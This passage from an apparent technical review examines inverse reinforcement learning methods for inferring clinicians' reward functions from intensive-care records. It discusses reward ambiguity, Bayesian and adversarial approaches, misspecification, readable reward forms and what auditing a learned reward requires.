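Researchers also use shaping deliberately, to give an algorithm feedback before the end of a stay, when survival is recorded. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as the potential. They add that the interim rewards in several published sepsis projects do not follow the shaping formula, so those rewards can change which treatment is best.

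Skalse and Abate describe one more source of ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. In the earlier example, the vasopressor raises the chance of normal pressure from 0.3 to 0.8. One reward gives 1 point whenever normal pressure follows. Another gives 0.8 points for using the drug and 0.3 for waiting, whatever happens next. Each action has the same average reward under both, so both lead to the same decisions, and charts can't show whether a doctor wants normal pressure or simply likes giving the drug.

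### When adding a constant changes the best treatment

Adding the same number to every reward makes no difference when every course of treatment lasts equally long or goes on forever. This is true in the setting Cao and colleagues study, and they say that the addition makes no difference, as accounts of IRL often do. Intensive-care stays end at different times, partly because of the treatment, so adding a number to every reward can make a difference there.

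Adding a constant to every daily reward can change which of two plans scores higher if the plans differ in length. For example, one plan might get a patient off a ventilator in three days and another in six, with the record ending when the patient comes off it. If each day on the ventilator scores −1, the quick plan scores −3 and the slow plan −6. Adding 2 to every daily reward changes the scores to 3 and 6, so the slow plan now scores higher.

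If the record instead covers ten days for every patient, with 0 for each day off the ventilator, the plans again score −3 and −6. Adding 2 to each of the ten days gives 17 and 14. The quick plan still scores higher because the constant is added ten times to both.

An analyst who adds a constant to a reward to make it tidier, for example so that the worst state scores zero, may therefore reverse its recommendations. The point that OVISS awarded for every hour survived is such a constant. For the same reason, when treatment affects the length of stay, doctors' decisions carry some information about the zero point of their reward.

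### What the decisions do determine

Cao and colleagues give an exact answer for the graded choice rule. Take the doctors' policy π, the transition probabilities T, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward explains the policy perfectly:

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Every reward that explains the policy has this form, so one number per state remains free. The AI Clinician's grid of 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 rewards to determine. The doctors' choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide 24 independent numbers per state, or 18,000 in total, leaving 750 numbers undetermined. This is why GLADIUS, the method that Rawat and Rust describe, needs someone to set the reward of one action in every state.

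A perfect fit to doctors' decisions proves little, because setting *v* to zero everywhere also gives a reward that fits perfectly. That reward is σ times the logarithm of the probability that doctors choose the treatment, which anyone can compute from a behaviour-cloning model.

Cao and colleagues prove that the decisions of two decision-makers with the same reward but different discount factors, or different enough transition probabilities, together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and three such experts. In medicine, these might be two hospitals whose doctors want the same things but whose patients respond differently to the same drug. Both requirements, shared goals and different responses, are hard to meet. If patients respond in nearly the same way,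 the two hospitals give nearly redundant equations for the reward, and small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

Cao and colleagues also show that a single decision-maker can suffice if the task has a fixed end, the reward does not change over time, the final reward is known, and the actions affect the patient's course in enough different ways. Changes in the decision-maker's choices as the end approaches then distinguish immediate from future rewards. This result is of little help in intensive care, where doctors have no such deadline.

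The usual remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. In the two-state example, suppose the reward must add one fixed weight for normal pressure and another for the drug. It then cannot reproduce the shaped column, where the drug is worth 4 points more than waiting at low pressure and 0.5 points less at normal pressure. This restriction singles out the original column, but it is an assumption about how doctors think that was not derived from the charts.

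Ambiguity in the reward is often harmless if the goal is only to find a policy. Skalse and Abate prove that if doctors follow the graded rule, every reward that explains their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, as long as patients' responses and the discount factor stay the same. If doctors always choose the best treatment, their decisions identify the best policies but usually not the ranking of the rest. Neither guarantee extends to a different hospital, where patients may respond differently.

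### Bayesian IRL

Instead of picking one reward from the set, Bayesian IRL gives a probability to each. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any decisions, and updates it with the records:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

D stands for the recorded decisions, ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π is the product over all decisions in D. Q(s, a) follows from R as before, but now assumes that every later choice is the best one. The result, called the posterior, raises the probability of rewards that make the recorded treatments likely.

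In the vasopressor example, where the doctor treated in 55 of 100 hours, a uniform prior over drug costs from 0 to 1 gives a posterior centred near 0.3, with about 90 per cent of its probability between 0.06 and 0.64. With 10,000 hours and the same proportion treated, that range would shrink to roughly 0.27 to 0.33. More data reduces sampling uncertainty but not reward ambiguity, because equivalent rewards make the records equally likely, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. A narrow posterior may therefore reflect the analyst's assumptions more than the doctors' behaviour.

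The calculation is also slow. The original method, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, moves through possible rewards in small steps and must find the best policy for each one. With a neural network, this could mean repeating a training run thousands of times.

### The ventilation and sedation study

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied Bayesian IRL to two linked decisions: when to take a patient off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give. It used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, 566 for training and 141 for testing, divided into ten-minute steps. Each of the eight possible actions combined having the ventilator on or off with one of four sedation levels. The state had 13 features, including whether the patient was on the ventilator.

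Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, but it never settled on a policy. They blamed the length of stay and the number of intubations, which strongly affect the feature totals and depend on matters such as bed shortages as well as on the doctors' skill. They then turned to Bayesian IRL. Their reward had three parts, based on the guidelines of a Pennsylvania hospital, with seven weights that add up to 1:

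| Part | Weight | What it applies to | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | C₁ | Breathing rate, heart rate and blood pH in the normal range | 0.26 |
| | C₂ | Penalty for a change of more than 20 per cent in one of these | 0.06 |
| Ventilator off | C₃ | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| | C₄ | Staying off it | 0.12 |
| | C₅ | Penalty for each oxygen or ventilator reading outside the limits for removal | 0.08 |
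| Ventilator on | C₆ | Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| | C₇ | Penalty for going back on it | 0.02 |

The main baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same formula and all seven weights set to one-seventh. On the test patients, the IRL policy matched 99.7 per cent of ventilator decisions and the baseline matched 99.6 per cent. For sedation, they matched 54.2 and 53.9 per cent, and for both decisions together, 53.9 and 53.5 per cent. Three other policies, trained with random weights, matched 14 to 24 per cent of the joint decisions.

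The agreement on ventilation is less impressive than it looks. A patient ventilated for three days passes through 432 ten-minute steps. A rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is will be wrong only at the step when clinicians take the patient off it, so the rule matches their decisions at 99.8 per cent of steps.

The learned weight for staying on the ventilator is twice that of the equal-weights baseline, and the weight for going back on it is a seventh of the baseline's, yet the two policies predict doctors' actions about equally well. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. A difference of 0.4 percentage points on 141 admissions, with no margin of error reported, cannot support that conclusion over the view that doctors weigh all seven items equally. Yu and colleagues also report that the learned policy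 relies most on age, heart rate and breathing rate, but the equal-weights policy relies on the same three. Although Bayesian IRL produces a distribution over rewards, the paper reports only one set of weights, so readers cannot see how many other sets would have predicted doctors' actions as well.

The text calls C₆ a cost, but the printed formula adds it for every step on the ventilator, and no weight can be negative. Read literally, the learned reward gives 0.28 points for staying on the ventilator and 0.12 for staying off. The poor results of the random weights fit this reading. All three random sets gave more weight to staying off, the baseline weighted the two equally, and the learned set favoured staying on. The doctors' decisions may have determined little more than which of the two gets more weight. If the printed sign is right, the reward favours long ventilation, the opposite of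 what Yu and colleagues say doctors want.

### AVRIL and its successor

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) made the Bayesian calculation fast enough for large medical datasets. Its method, AVRIL, avoids solving the treatment problem again for each candidate reward. It uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, and trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other estimates the long-run value of each treatment, which provides the policy. Subtracting the discounted value of the next recorded treatment from the value of the present one gives an implied reward. Training makes this implied reward more likely under the first network's distribution.

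Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III with daily decisions about ventilation, alone or combined with antibiotics. On both tasks, it predicted doctors' actions more accurately than behaviour cloning and several other offline methods. A neural-network reward for ventilation rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below the average, which makes clinical sense. In a simpler reward, a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, blood pressure had the largest weight. These rewards can only be checked for plausibility, since nobody knows the doctors' true reward.

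On an artificial grid with a known reward, AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward was highest in places that the demonstrations did not cover. Doctors need to know which parts of a reward rest on very few cases, and uncertainty estimates could show them, but AVRIL's turned out to be too small to be useful.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared AVRIL with a new method, QVIRL, on 100 random grids. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward about nine times in ten. AVRIL's intervals contained it in 52 per cent of grid squares, QVIRL's in 90 per cent, and those of a much slower method that samples from the true posterior in 89 per cent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, the policy based on AVRIL's average reward scored −22 and QVIRL's scored 71.

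AVRIL is overconfident because it ties the whole distribution of rewards to a single estimate of the long-run values, as if the best policy were already known. Its results also depend heavily on how strongly it enforces this constraint. The posterior falls back to the prior if the constraint is too weak, and shrinks almost to a single reward if it is too strong. QVIRL instead learns a distribution over the long-run values, including how they vary together, and derives the rewards from it.

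Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on grids, simulated driving and video games, not on patients. In the grids, the demonstrators followed the choice rule that the methods assume. Doctors may not follow that rule, and a well-calibrated posterior does not correct for the mismatch.

### When the model of the clinician is slightly wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that the standard models of the decision-maker are wrong in most applications. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong σ under the graded rule only rescales the reward, which is harmless if the scale is free. If the analyst has fixed one weight in advance, the error ends up in the other weights, as it did in the drug's cost in the vasopressor example. The rule that doctors always choose the best treatment is not robust to any error.

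Mistakes about the discount factor are far more serious, as the patient with low or normal pressure shows. Suppose the original reward is shaped again, this time with a potential of −100 for normal pressure. Giving the drug at low pressure now scores −90.5, and an hour at normal pressure without it scores 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, treating is still worth 8.5 points. With 0.89, staying at normal pressure is worth 100, so treating is worth −90.5 + 0.89 × 100 = −1.5. Never treating is worth 0, so the best policy is to leave the pressure low. Under the original reward, treating is still clearly best at 0.89.

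Since the potential can be arbitrarily large, such pairs of rewards exist for any difference in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They show that an error of any size in the discount factor can put the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities, which represent the doctor's beliefs about what each treatment does. Analysts usually choose the discount factor by convention, and charts do not record what a doctor expected a drug to do.

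Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their results describe the worst case across all possible rewards, not the typical error. One result, that tiny changes in the observed policy can have the same effect, depends on true rewards very close to zero, which they regard as unlikely in practice. Limiting the reward to a few sensible features with moderate weights would exclude extreme values such as the −90.5 above. Nobody has shown how large the error typically is when a reward is learned from doctors' decisions.

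Learning the choice rule from the same charts still does not determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate what people want from how they fall short of it.

### What a clinician can conclude from one reward

A learned reward is one of a set of rewards consistent with the doctors' decisions, and which one a clinician sees also depends on the analyst's choice of features, zero point, discount factor and prior. A plausible reward is therefore weak evidence that doctors have the goals it describes, and a positive weight on a drug does not show that they like giving it.

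Equivalent rewards still agree on how much better one treatment is than another in a given state, as with the differences of 8.5 and 7.65 points in both columns of the table. If a reward ranks withholding the drug above giving it to a patient in shock, a doctor can therefore object to that ranking, whichever of the equivalent rewards is shown. An absurd weight is also a sign that something is wrong, though the fault could lie with the features, the assumed response to treatment, the records or the doctors.

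Ratios between weights can be interpreted only within a fixed form of reward, and only if the analyst has checked that quite different ratios fit worse. In the ventilation study, the equal-weights baseline was such a check, and it fit almost as well, within half a percentage point.

Analysts could also show clinicians several very different rewards that fit the records equally well. A doctor who sees both columns of the table can immediately say that the drug is a burden and reject the shaped reward, which more charts could never rule out.

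## Reward functions a clinician can read

A doctor gives a vasopressor for the blood pressure it should produce. One way to write down the doctor's goal is therefore as a preference between outcomes: the pressure expected in an hour with the drug, and the pressure expected without it. Only one of the two will happen. The other is a counterfactual outcome, what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, built a reward from such outcomes:

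R(h, a) = w₁ E[Y₁(a) | h] + w₂ E[Y₂(a) | h] + …

Here *h* is the patient's history, meaning all measurements and treatments so far. Y₁(a) is the value the first measurement would have at the next step if the doctor chose treatment *a*, and E[… | h] is its expected value given the history. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but each feature is now a predicted outcome.

The reward here depends only on outcomes, so it assumes that no doctor likes giving a drug for its own sake. It can also account for something a doctor dislikes about a drug only if that shows up in some measurement by the next step. If the harm from a high vasopressor dose appears days later, the formula cannot represent the doctor's wish to keep the dose low.

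### What the estimates assume

Nobody observes a counterfactual outcome, so a model has to estimate it from other patients. Bica and colleagues make three assumptions that are standard in causal inference:

- Consistency: the outcome in the chart is the one that the recorded treatment produces in that patient. This is doubtful if "medium dose" covers very different infusions.
- Overlap: in every situation, each treatment has some chance of being the doctor's choice.
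- No hidden confounders: the chart contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The overlap assumption is in some tension with IRL. Doctors who always chose the best treatment would be the easiest to explain, but their records would not show what the alternatives do. Some randomness in their choices is enough to satisfy the assumption.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a simple comparison of treated and untreated hours can mislead when sicker patients get more treatment, as in the earlier example of early fluids. Suppose doctors gave a drug in 90 of 100 hours with very sick patients and in 30 of 300 hours with less sick patients. The drug raises the chance of normal pressure from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first group and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the second. Across both groups, pressure is normal after 60 per cent of treated hours and 68 per cent of untreated hours,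 so the drug looks harmful.

A common correction, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each hour by the overall frequency of its treatment divided by the probability of that treatment for that patient. Doctors gave the drug in 30 per cent of all hours but in 90 per cent of hours with very sick patients, so a treated hour with a very sick patient counts as 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third of an hour, and an untreated one counts as 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or seven hours. After weighting, both groups have the drug in 30 per cent of hours, and pressure is normal after 80 per cent of treated hours and 57.5 per cent of untreated ones. This difference matches the drug's true effect. But the ten untreated hours of very sick patients now make up a quarter of the untreated total, so a few odd records among them could distort the estimate.

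Bica and colleagues used a different correction. Their model summarises each patient's history, keeping as little information as possible about which treatment came next, and predicts outcomes from that summary.

### Counterfactual IRL, step by step

Their main example is a cancer treatment that shrinks a tumour but worsens side effects. The reward is a weighted sum of the expected tumour volume and the expected side effects. A doctor would like both to be zero, so both weights are negative. Weights of −0.7 for the tumour and −0.3 for side effects describe a doctor who treats aggressively, and −0.3 and −0.7 describe a cautious one. The method, counterfactual IRL, finds the weights as follows:

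1. Train a model that predicts the next tumour volume and side effects for any history, with and without treatment.
2. Add up the predicted outcomes along each recorded course of treatment, discounting later steps, and average over patients. This gives the doctor's feature expectations.
3. Choose random weights and compute the best policy for them, using the model to predict how patients respond.
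4. Estimate that policy's feature expectations. The model predicts one step ahead from a recorded history, and a second network estimates the total from there on.
5. Subtract the policy's totals from the doctor's. The differences are the new weights. Compute the best policy for them and repeat from step 4 until the gap is very small.

Suppose the doctor's patients accumulate 4 units of tumour volume and 2 of side effects, and patients under the first policy accumulate 6 and 5. The new weights are 4 − 6 = −2 for tumour volume and 2 − 5 = −3 for side effects, so the next policy puts the most emphasis on reducing side effects, where the gap between the first policy and the doctor was largest. In later rounds, the algorithm compares the doctor with a blend of the policies tried so far.

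Counterfactual IRL can start from random weights because its model predicts the effects of treatments the doctor did not choose, whereas the method of Lee and colleagues has to start from a cloned policy. However, if no similar patient received a treatment, the model has to extrapolate its effects. The overlap assumption says that such cases don't occur, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate when they do.

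### Simulated tumours and real antibiotics

Bica and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated courses of treatment, in which a patient's response depended on the previous five steps. The simulated doctor was cautious, with weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the heavier one on side effects. Over ten training runs, counterfactual IRL came closest to these weights. Without the correction for confounding, the method still put more weight on side effects, but its weights varied much more between runs. When it also ignored the patient's history, it failed to recover the weights.

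The policies differed in the same way. Counterfactual IRL chose the doctor's action 81.8 per cent of the time, the version without the correction 77.8 per cent, and the one without the history 62.5 per cent. The team repeated the comparison for three sets of weights and two discount factors, and counterfactual IRL matched the doctor most often in all six cases, 73.2 to 89.5 per cent of the time. But the simulated doctor's reward was a weighted sum, the form the method assumes, so the experiment tested whether the method could find the weights and not whether real doctors' goals are weighted sums.

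The team then applied the method to 6,631 patients from MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics in intensive care. Its policy matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5 per cent without the correction and 75.3 per cent for a version of Lee and colleagues' method extended to use patient histories. The largest weight was on reducing temperature, followed by the white-cell count. Both make clinical sense, because doctors start antibiotics when fever and white cells suggest an infection and consider stopping them when both return to normal.

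This check is weaker than it looks. The published chart of the weights shows their size but not their sign, so a clinician cannot tell whether the smaller weights have sensible signs. A single weight on temperature also cannot be right at both ends of the scale. If lower temperatures earn more reward, a fall from 37 to 35 °C earns as much as a fall from 39 to 37 °C, although 35 °C is dangerously cold and can be a sign of sepsis. Bica and colleagues suggest that modellers could use medical knowledge to define non-linear features, as long as the result stays readable. They also stress that the weights describe how doctors behave in effect, and that doctors need not think in weighted sums.

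### Adversarial IRL

In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) still rewarded predicted outcomes but replaced each single weight with a curve. Counterfactual IRL compares feature totals, which works only when the reward is a weighted sum, so they used adversarial IRL, a 2018 method that can learn a reward of any shape.

It trains two models against each other. The generator is a policy that proposes treatments. The discriminator is a classifier that looks at one step of care and estimates the probability that it came from the clinicians and not from the generator. The generator earns more reward for steps that resemble the clinicians' work, so its choices move towards theirs, and the discriminator must then find subtler differences. Training ends when it can no longer tell the two apart. The discriminator has a special form:

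D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that the step came from the clinicians, π(a | s) is the generator's probability of choosing that treatment, and *f* is the part the discriminator learns. Suppose clinicians treat a certain kind of patient 80 per cent of the time and the generator treats them 50 per cent of the time. Given equal numbers of steps from each, the probability that a step treating such a patient came from the clinicians is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. To output that value, the discriminator must set exp(*f*) to 0.8, the clinicians' probability of treating. The generator then treats more often, and when it reaches 80 per cent, D is 0.5.

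At this point *f* is only the logarithm of the clinicians' probability of treating, so it adds nothing to behaviour cloning. To get a reward out of it, adversarial IRL splits *f* into two parts:

f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part, made of the two *h* terms, has the same form as potential-based shaping and is meant to absorb it, leaving *g* as the reward. The formula of Cao and colleagues implies that this can single out a reward only if the form of *g* is restricted. Chang and colleagues restricted *g* to a sum of curves over the patient's next measurements.

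### One curve for each measurement

Their reward is a generalized additive model, a form that statisticians have used since the 1980s:

g(s′) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₂₉(x₂₉)

The *x* values are the patient's 29 measurements at the next step. Each measurement has its own curve, which can rise, fall, level off or peak in the middle, and the reward is the sum of the curves' heights at the patient's values. A clinician can see whether the temperature curve peaks between 36 and 38 °C. A linear reward is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

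Chang and colleagues trained one network to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, given the patient's history. They used these probabilities for inverse propensity weighting when they trained a second network, the transition model, to predict the patient's next measurements under any treatment.

The program limits how much it relies on these predictions. It never simulates more than one step beyond a recorded state, and simulated steps count half as much as recorded ones in the generator's training. If the generator picks the same treatment as the clinician, the program uses the outcome in the chart. Training also includes behaviour-cloning regularisation, a penalty that keeps the generator close to a cloned policy and shrinks to zero by the halfway point.

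Chang and colleagues first tested the method on a sepsis simulator with four vital signs, three treatments that can each be on or off, and 1,440 possible states. They used the simulator's true transition probabilities, so errors in predicting outcomes played no part. In one version, the simulated expert's reward was additive, with the highest scores for normal readings. In the other it was linear. The table shows the reward that each learned policy earned, with a discount factor of 0.9:

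| Form of the learned reward | Expert's reward is additive | Expert's reward is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | −0.894 | 1.682 |
| Neural network | −0.947 | 1.687 |
| Linear | −6.449 | 1.698 |
| Linear, method of Bica and colleagues | −7.637 | 1.629 |
| The expert itself | −0.883 | 1.708 |

A linear reward leads to a very poor policy if the expert aims for a normal range, whereas an additive reward loses almost nothing if the expert's reward is linear, because its curves can come out nearly straight. Predicting outcomes also helped. An additive reward based instead on the patient's current state earned −0.931 in the first column, and its curves were further from the true ones.

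### Equal accuracy, opposite goals

For the hospital test, Chang and colleagues used 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, limited to adults who received at least two treatments for low blood pressure in their first 72 hours. They divided each stay into two-hour steps and sorted fluids and vasopressors into four levels each, which gives 16 possible actions.

The additive reward produced a policy that matched 74.7 per cent of clinicians' decisions on held-out patients. The linear reward reached 74.8 per cent, a neural-network reward 74.4 per cent, and plain behaviour cloning 72.0 per cent. The three rewards' scores are within half a percentage point of each other, about as much as each score varied between test runs, so action matching gives no reason to prefer one reward over another.

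The rewards themselves disagree about what clinicians want:

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | Rises above 65 mmHg, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Drops sharply above 2 mmol/L | Higher is better |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low pressure scores worst | Lower is better |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | More alert is better | Closer to coma is better |
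| Urine output | Low output scores much worse | Lower is better |
| Temperature | Best between 36 and 38 °C | Higher is better |
| Heart rate | Slower is better | Slower is better |

A reward that increases with lactate favours patients in worse shock. A doctor following the second column would lower blood pressure that is already low and prefer patients in a coma. The paper reports that the linear reward contradicted medical expectations for 10 of the 16 measurements it discusses in detail. The usual accuracy test ranks this reward first by a tenth of a point, but a clinician reading the weights would reject it within seconds.

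### Why the signs reversed

Chang and colleagues believe that, because a linear reward cannot fit a curved preference, the algorithm improved the fit by changing the sign of the weight on a related measurement.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor cares only about mean blood pressure and wants it to be at least 65. Take three patients:

| Mean pressure | Systolic pressure | Doctor's reward |
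|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0 |
| 70 | 110 | 1 |
| 90 | 160 | 1 |

A linear function of mean pressure alone cannot give 0, 1 and 1. Adding systolic pressure makes an exact fit possible, with a weight of 0.125 on mean pressure, −0.05 on systolic pressure, and a constant. From the first patient to the second, the reward rises by 0.125 × 20 − 0.05 × 30 = 1. From the second to the third, it changes by 0.125 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 0, because the negative weight cancels the gain from higher mean pressure where the doctor's preference levels off. These weights predict the doctor's choices perfectly among these patients, but the negative one wrongly suggests that the doctor wants lower systolic pressure. The hospital result also had a small positive slope for mean pressure and a negative one for systolic pressure.

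Rigidity cannot be the whole explanation. When Chang and colleagues repeated the simulation with a discount factor of 0.5, the linear method got the sign for glucose wrong even though the expert's reward was linear and the transition model was perfect. Its policy still earned 0.343, compared with the expert's 0.345. The expert's decisions evidently depended so little on glucose that the data could not determine the sign.

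Overlapping measurements have a similar effect. The 29 measurements include both haemoglobin and haematocrit, and haematocrit in per cent is usually about three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. In these units, adding 3 to the haemoglobin weight and subtracting 1 from the haematocrit weight barely changes the total reward, but it can reverse the sign of either weight. Additive curves have the same problem. A team could guard against it by keeping one measurement from each closely related group, or by refitting the reward on different samples of patients and showing clinicians which signs change.

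A poor transition model could also reverse signs, as in the example of the drug that seemed to lower blood pressure. Chang and colleagues warn that results may be meaningless if this model is badly tuned. But the linear and additive rewards used the same approach to predicting outcomes, so they probably differ mainly because of their form.

### How well the additive reward holds up

The additive curves also contain errors. The reward stays high at a systolic pressure of about 200, which is dangerous. It is also high when the partial pressure of oxygen in the blood is below 80 mmHg, where Chang and colleagues say it should not be, and at a heart rate of 20, which would be an emergency. They call the first two errors artefacts and attribute the systolic one to their curves, which consist of many small decision trees and tend to stay flat at the ends. Few patients have such extreme readings,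 so there is little data to correct the curve there. A clinician can spot these errors on a plot, and they would be easier to explain if the plot also showed how many patients had readings in each range.

Chang and colleagues also compared their curves with a loose standard. For mean pressure and lactate, they used a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier project. For most other measurements, they used normal ranges from health websites such as Mayo Clinic, WebMD and Healthline. Doctors treating a patient with shock don't necessarily aim for the normal range of a healthy adult. Some of the ranges are also questionable. The one for potassium starts at 2.5 mmol/L, although laboratories usually put the lower limit near 3.5 and doctors treat 2.5 as dangerously low.

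The paper also says that a sharp drop in reward at a urea nitrogen level of about 8 matches the normal range of 2.1 to 8.5. That range is in millimoles per litre, but MIMIC-III records urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, where the normal range is about 6 to 24. Unless the team converted the units, the drop falls within the normal range, far below its upper limit. The claim that the additive curves recovered precise clinical thresholds depends on details like this, although the reversed signs for lactate and consciousness do not.

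The policies had further problems. The additive reward's policy gave both fluids and vasopressors, as clinicians do, but more often and in higher doses. Chang and colleagues suspect that their transition model needs a large dose before it predicts any noticeable change. The reward may also contribute, because it scores only the patient's measurements and doesn't penalize giving drugs. The linear reward's policy gave only fluids and no vasopressors.

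The policy without vasopressors could match three-quarters of clinicians' decisions mainly because behaviour-cloning regularisation trained it to imitate them. When the team removed this regularisation, the additive method's action matching fell from 74.7 to 12.9 per cent. Random choice among the 16 possible actions would match about 6 per cent. The learned reward therefore accounts for at most the 2.7 points by which the method beat cloning. Chang and colleagues caution that regularisation and early stopping can produce good accuracy without a good reward.

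In the same series of tests, a version without the shaping term *h* matched 74.5 per cent of actions, almost as many as the full method. Shaping leaves decisions unchanged, so action matching cannot show whether *h* is necessary. Only a comparison of the curves could show that, and the paper reports none for this version on the hospital data.

### What each form can express and what it hides

A linear reward is the quickest to read because it has one weight per measurement. It suits measurements that are always better when higher or always better when lower, such as tumour size. It cannot express a target range, which most vital signs have. Its apparent simplicity is also its main danger, because a weight may be correcting for another measurement's poor fit, and the list of weights does not show this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also names linearity as the main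 limitation of Bica and colleagues' method.

An additive reward can express ranges and thresholds, but the clinician has to read 29 plots. It cannot express how the meaning of one reading depends on another. For example, a blood oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg is unremarkable in a patient breathing room air and alarming in one on pure oxygen, but an additive reward gives it the same score in both. A modeller who knows this can add the ratio of blood oxygen pressure to the fraction of oxygen breathed in as a separate measurement. The modeller can also add curves for pairs of measurements, but this turns some of the plots into heat maps, which are harder to read.

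Readers also need to look at related curves together. The additive reward's curve for mean pressure falls above 100, which partly offsets its mistake at a systolic pressure of 200, because the two pressures usually rise together. The height of a curve has no fixed meaning, so Chang and colleagues had to rescale the linear and additive rewards to a similar range before plotting them side by side. A clinician can therefore compare the curves' shapes but not their absolute heights.

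A neural-network reward can express all of this, including any interaction between measurements, but a clinician cannot read it, and it did not improve accuracy on the hospital data. Interactions may still matter to doctors, since action matching depends so little on the reward, but nobody has shown a benefit in this task that would justify giving up legibility. Decision trees can express interactions and remain readable, but the number of branches grows quickly, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez limited theirs to five measurements.

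### Newer readable forms

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the choice beyond weights and curves. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward written as a short Python program. A large language model reads examples of expert and random behaviour and writes several candidate programs that should score the expert's states higher. The method scores each program with the same kind of discriminator as adversarial IRL, keeps the best, and shows the language model the states the programs scored wrongly so it can revise the code. After many rounds, GRACE can also train an agent on the best program and use the agent's behaviour as new examples of what the expert would not do.

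The method needs few demonstrations. In a set of simple maze games, it learned from eight expert runs per task, while a standard adversarial method had 2,000. A single agent trained on its reward for all the tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the adversarial method and 95 per cent for an agent trained on the true reward. It did less well on some tasks, including one that required opening matching doors, where its agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent with the true reward. It also performed poorly at controlling a simulated humanoid robot, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model could not process the long lists of numbers involved.

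A program can state a rule such as "penalise low oxygen more if the patient is on pure oxygen" in a line that a clinician could check with a little help. Sapora and colleagues did not test the method in medicine, where it would face two difficulties. Hospitals have no records of random treatment to use as bad examples, so a transition model would have to generate them, and they would depend on its assumptions. The language model is also trained on medical textbooks, so it might write a program that rewards normal lactate because textbooks recommend it, even if the doctors in the records were pursuing something else. Clinicians would then approve a reward that is wrong about those doctors.

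A reward that scores each moment separately also cannot express goals that depend on order, such as stabilising a patient's blood pressure first and only then reducing the vasopressor. A reward machine can express such goals using a diagram of a few stages, with rules for moving between them and a separate reward for each move. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove that an algorithm can recover such a machine from an expert's policy, given long enough sequences of events. The algorithm recovers the machine only up to a set of equivalent ones, so reward ambiguity remains. The proof also assumes that the expert's choices are optimal and that their probabilities are known, which hospital records cannot guarantee.

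Ambiguity can even help make a reward function readable, because a learned reward can be replaced with an equivalent one that is easier to read. The 2025 survey describes a method by Jenner and Gleave that does this, for instance by finding an equivalent reward that is zero in most states or changes smoothly. In the earlier example of the patient with low or normal pressure, the method could look for a simpler equivalent of a reward function that seems to reward giving the drug. The simplest version is not necessarily the doctor's own, but it leaves the clinician with fewer puzzling numbers to explain.

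Reward models for chatbots are also hard to interpret. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) build a model that scores an answer on concepts people can understand, then combines the scores into a reward. They ask people to label only the most informative examples. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead extracts readable features from a language model's internal activity and lets users adjust the weight of each one. A medical version of the first approach could ask clinicians to label concepts such as "in shock" or "ready to come off the ventilator", which would replace 29 curves with a few judgements. But clinicians would then have to audit both how the model makes each judgement and how much that judgement counts towards the reward.

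## What an audit of a learned reward requires

Auditing a learned reward means checking it against stated criteria, documenting the check, and having the power to reject or change the reward. A reward is auditable if people who did not develop it can do all three. Besides a formula they can read, they need to know which records the reward was learned from, which policy it leads to, and what would count as a failure.

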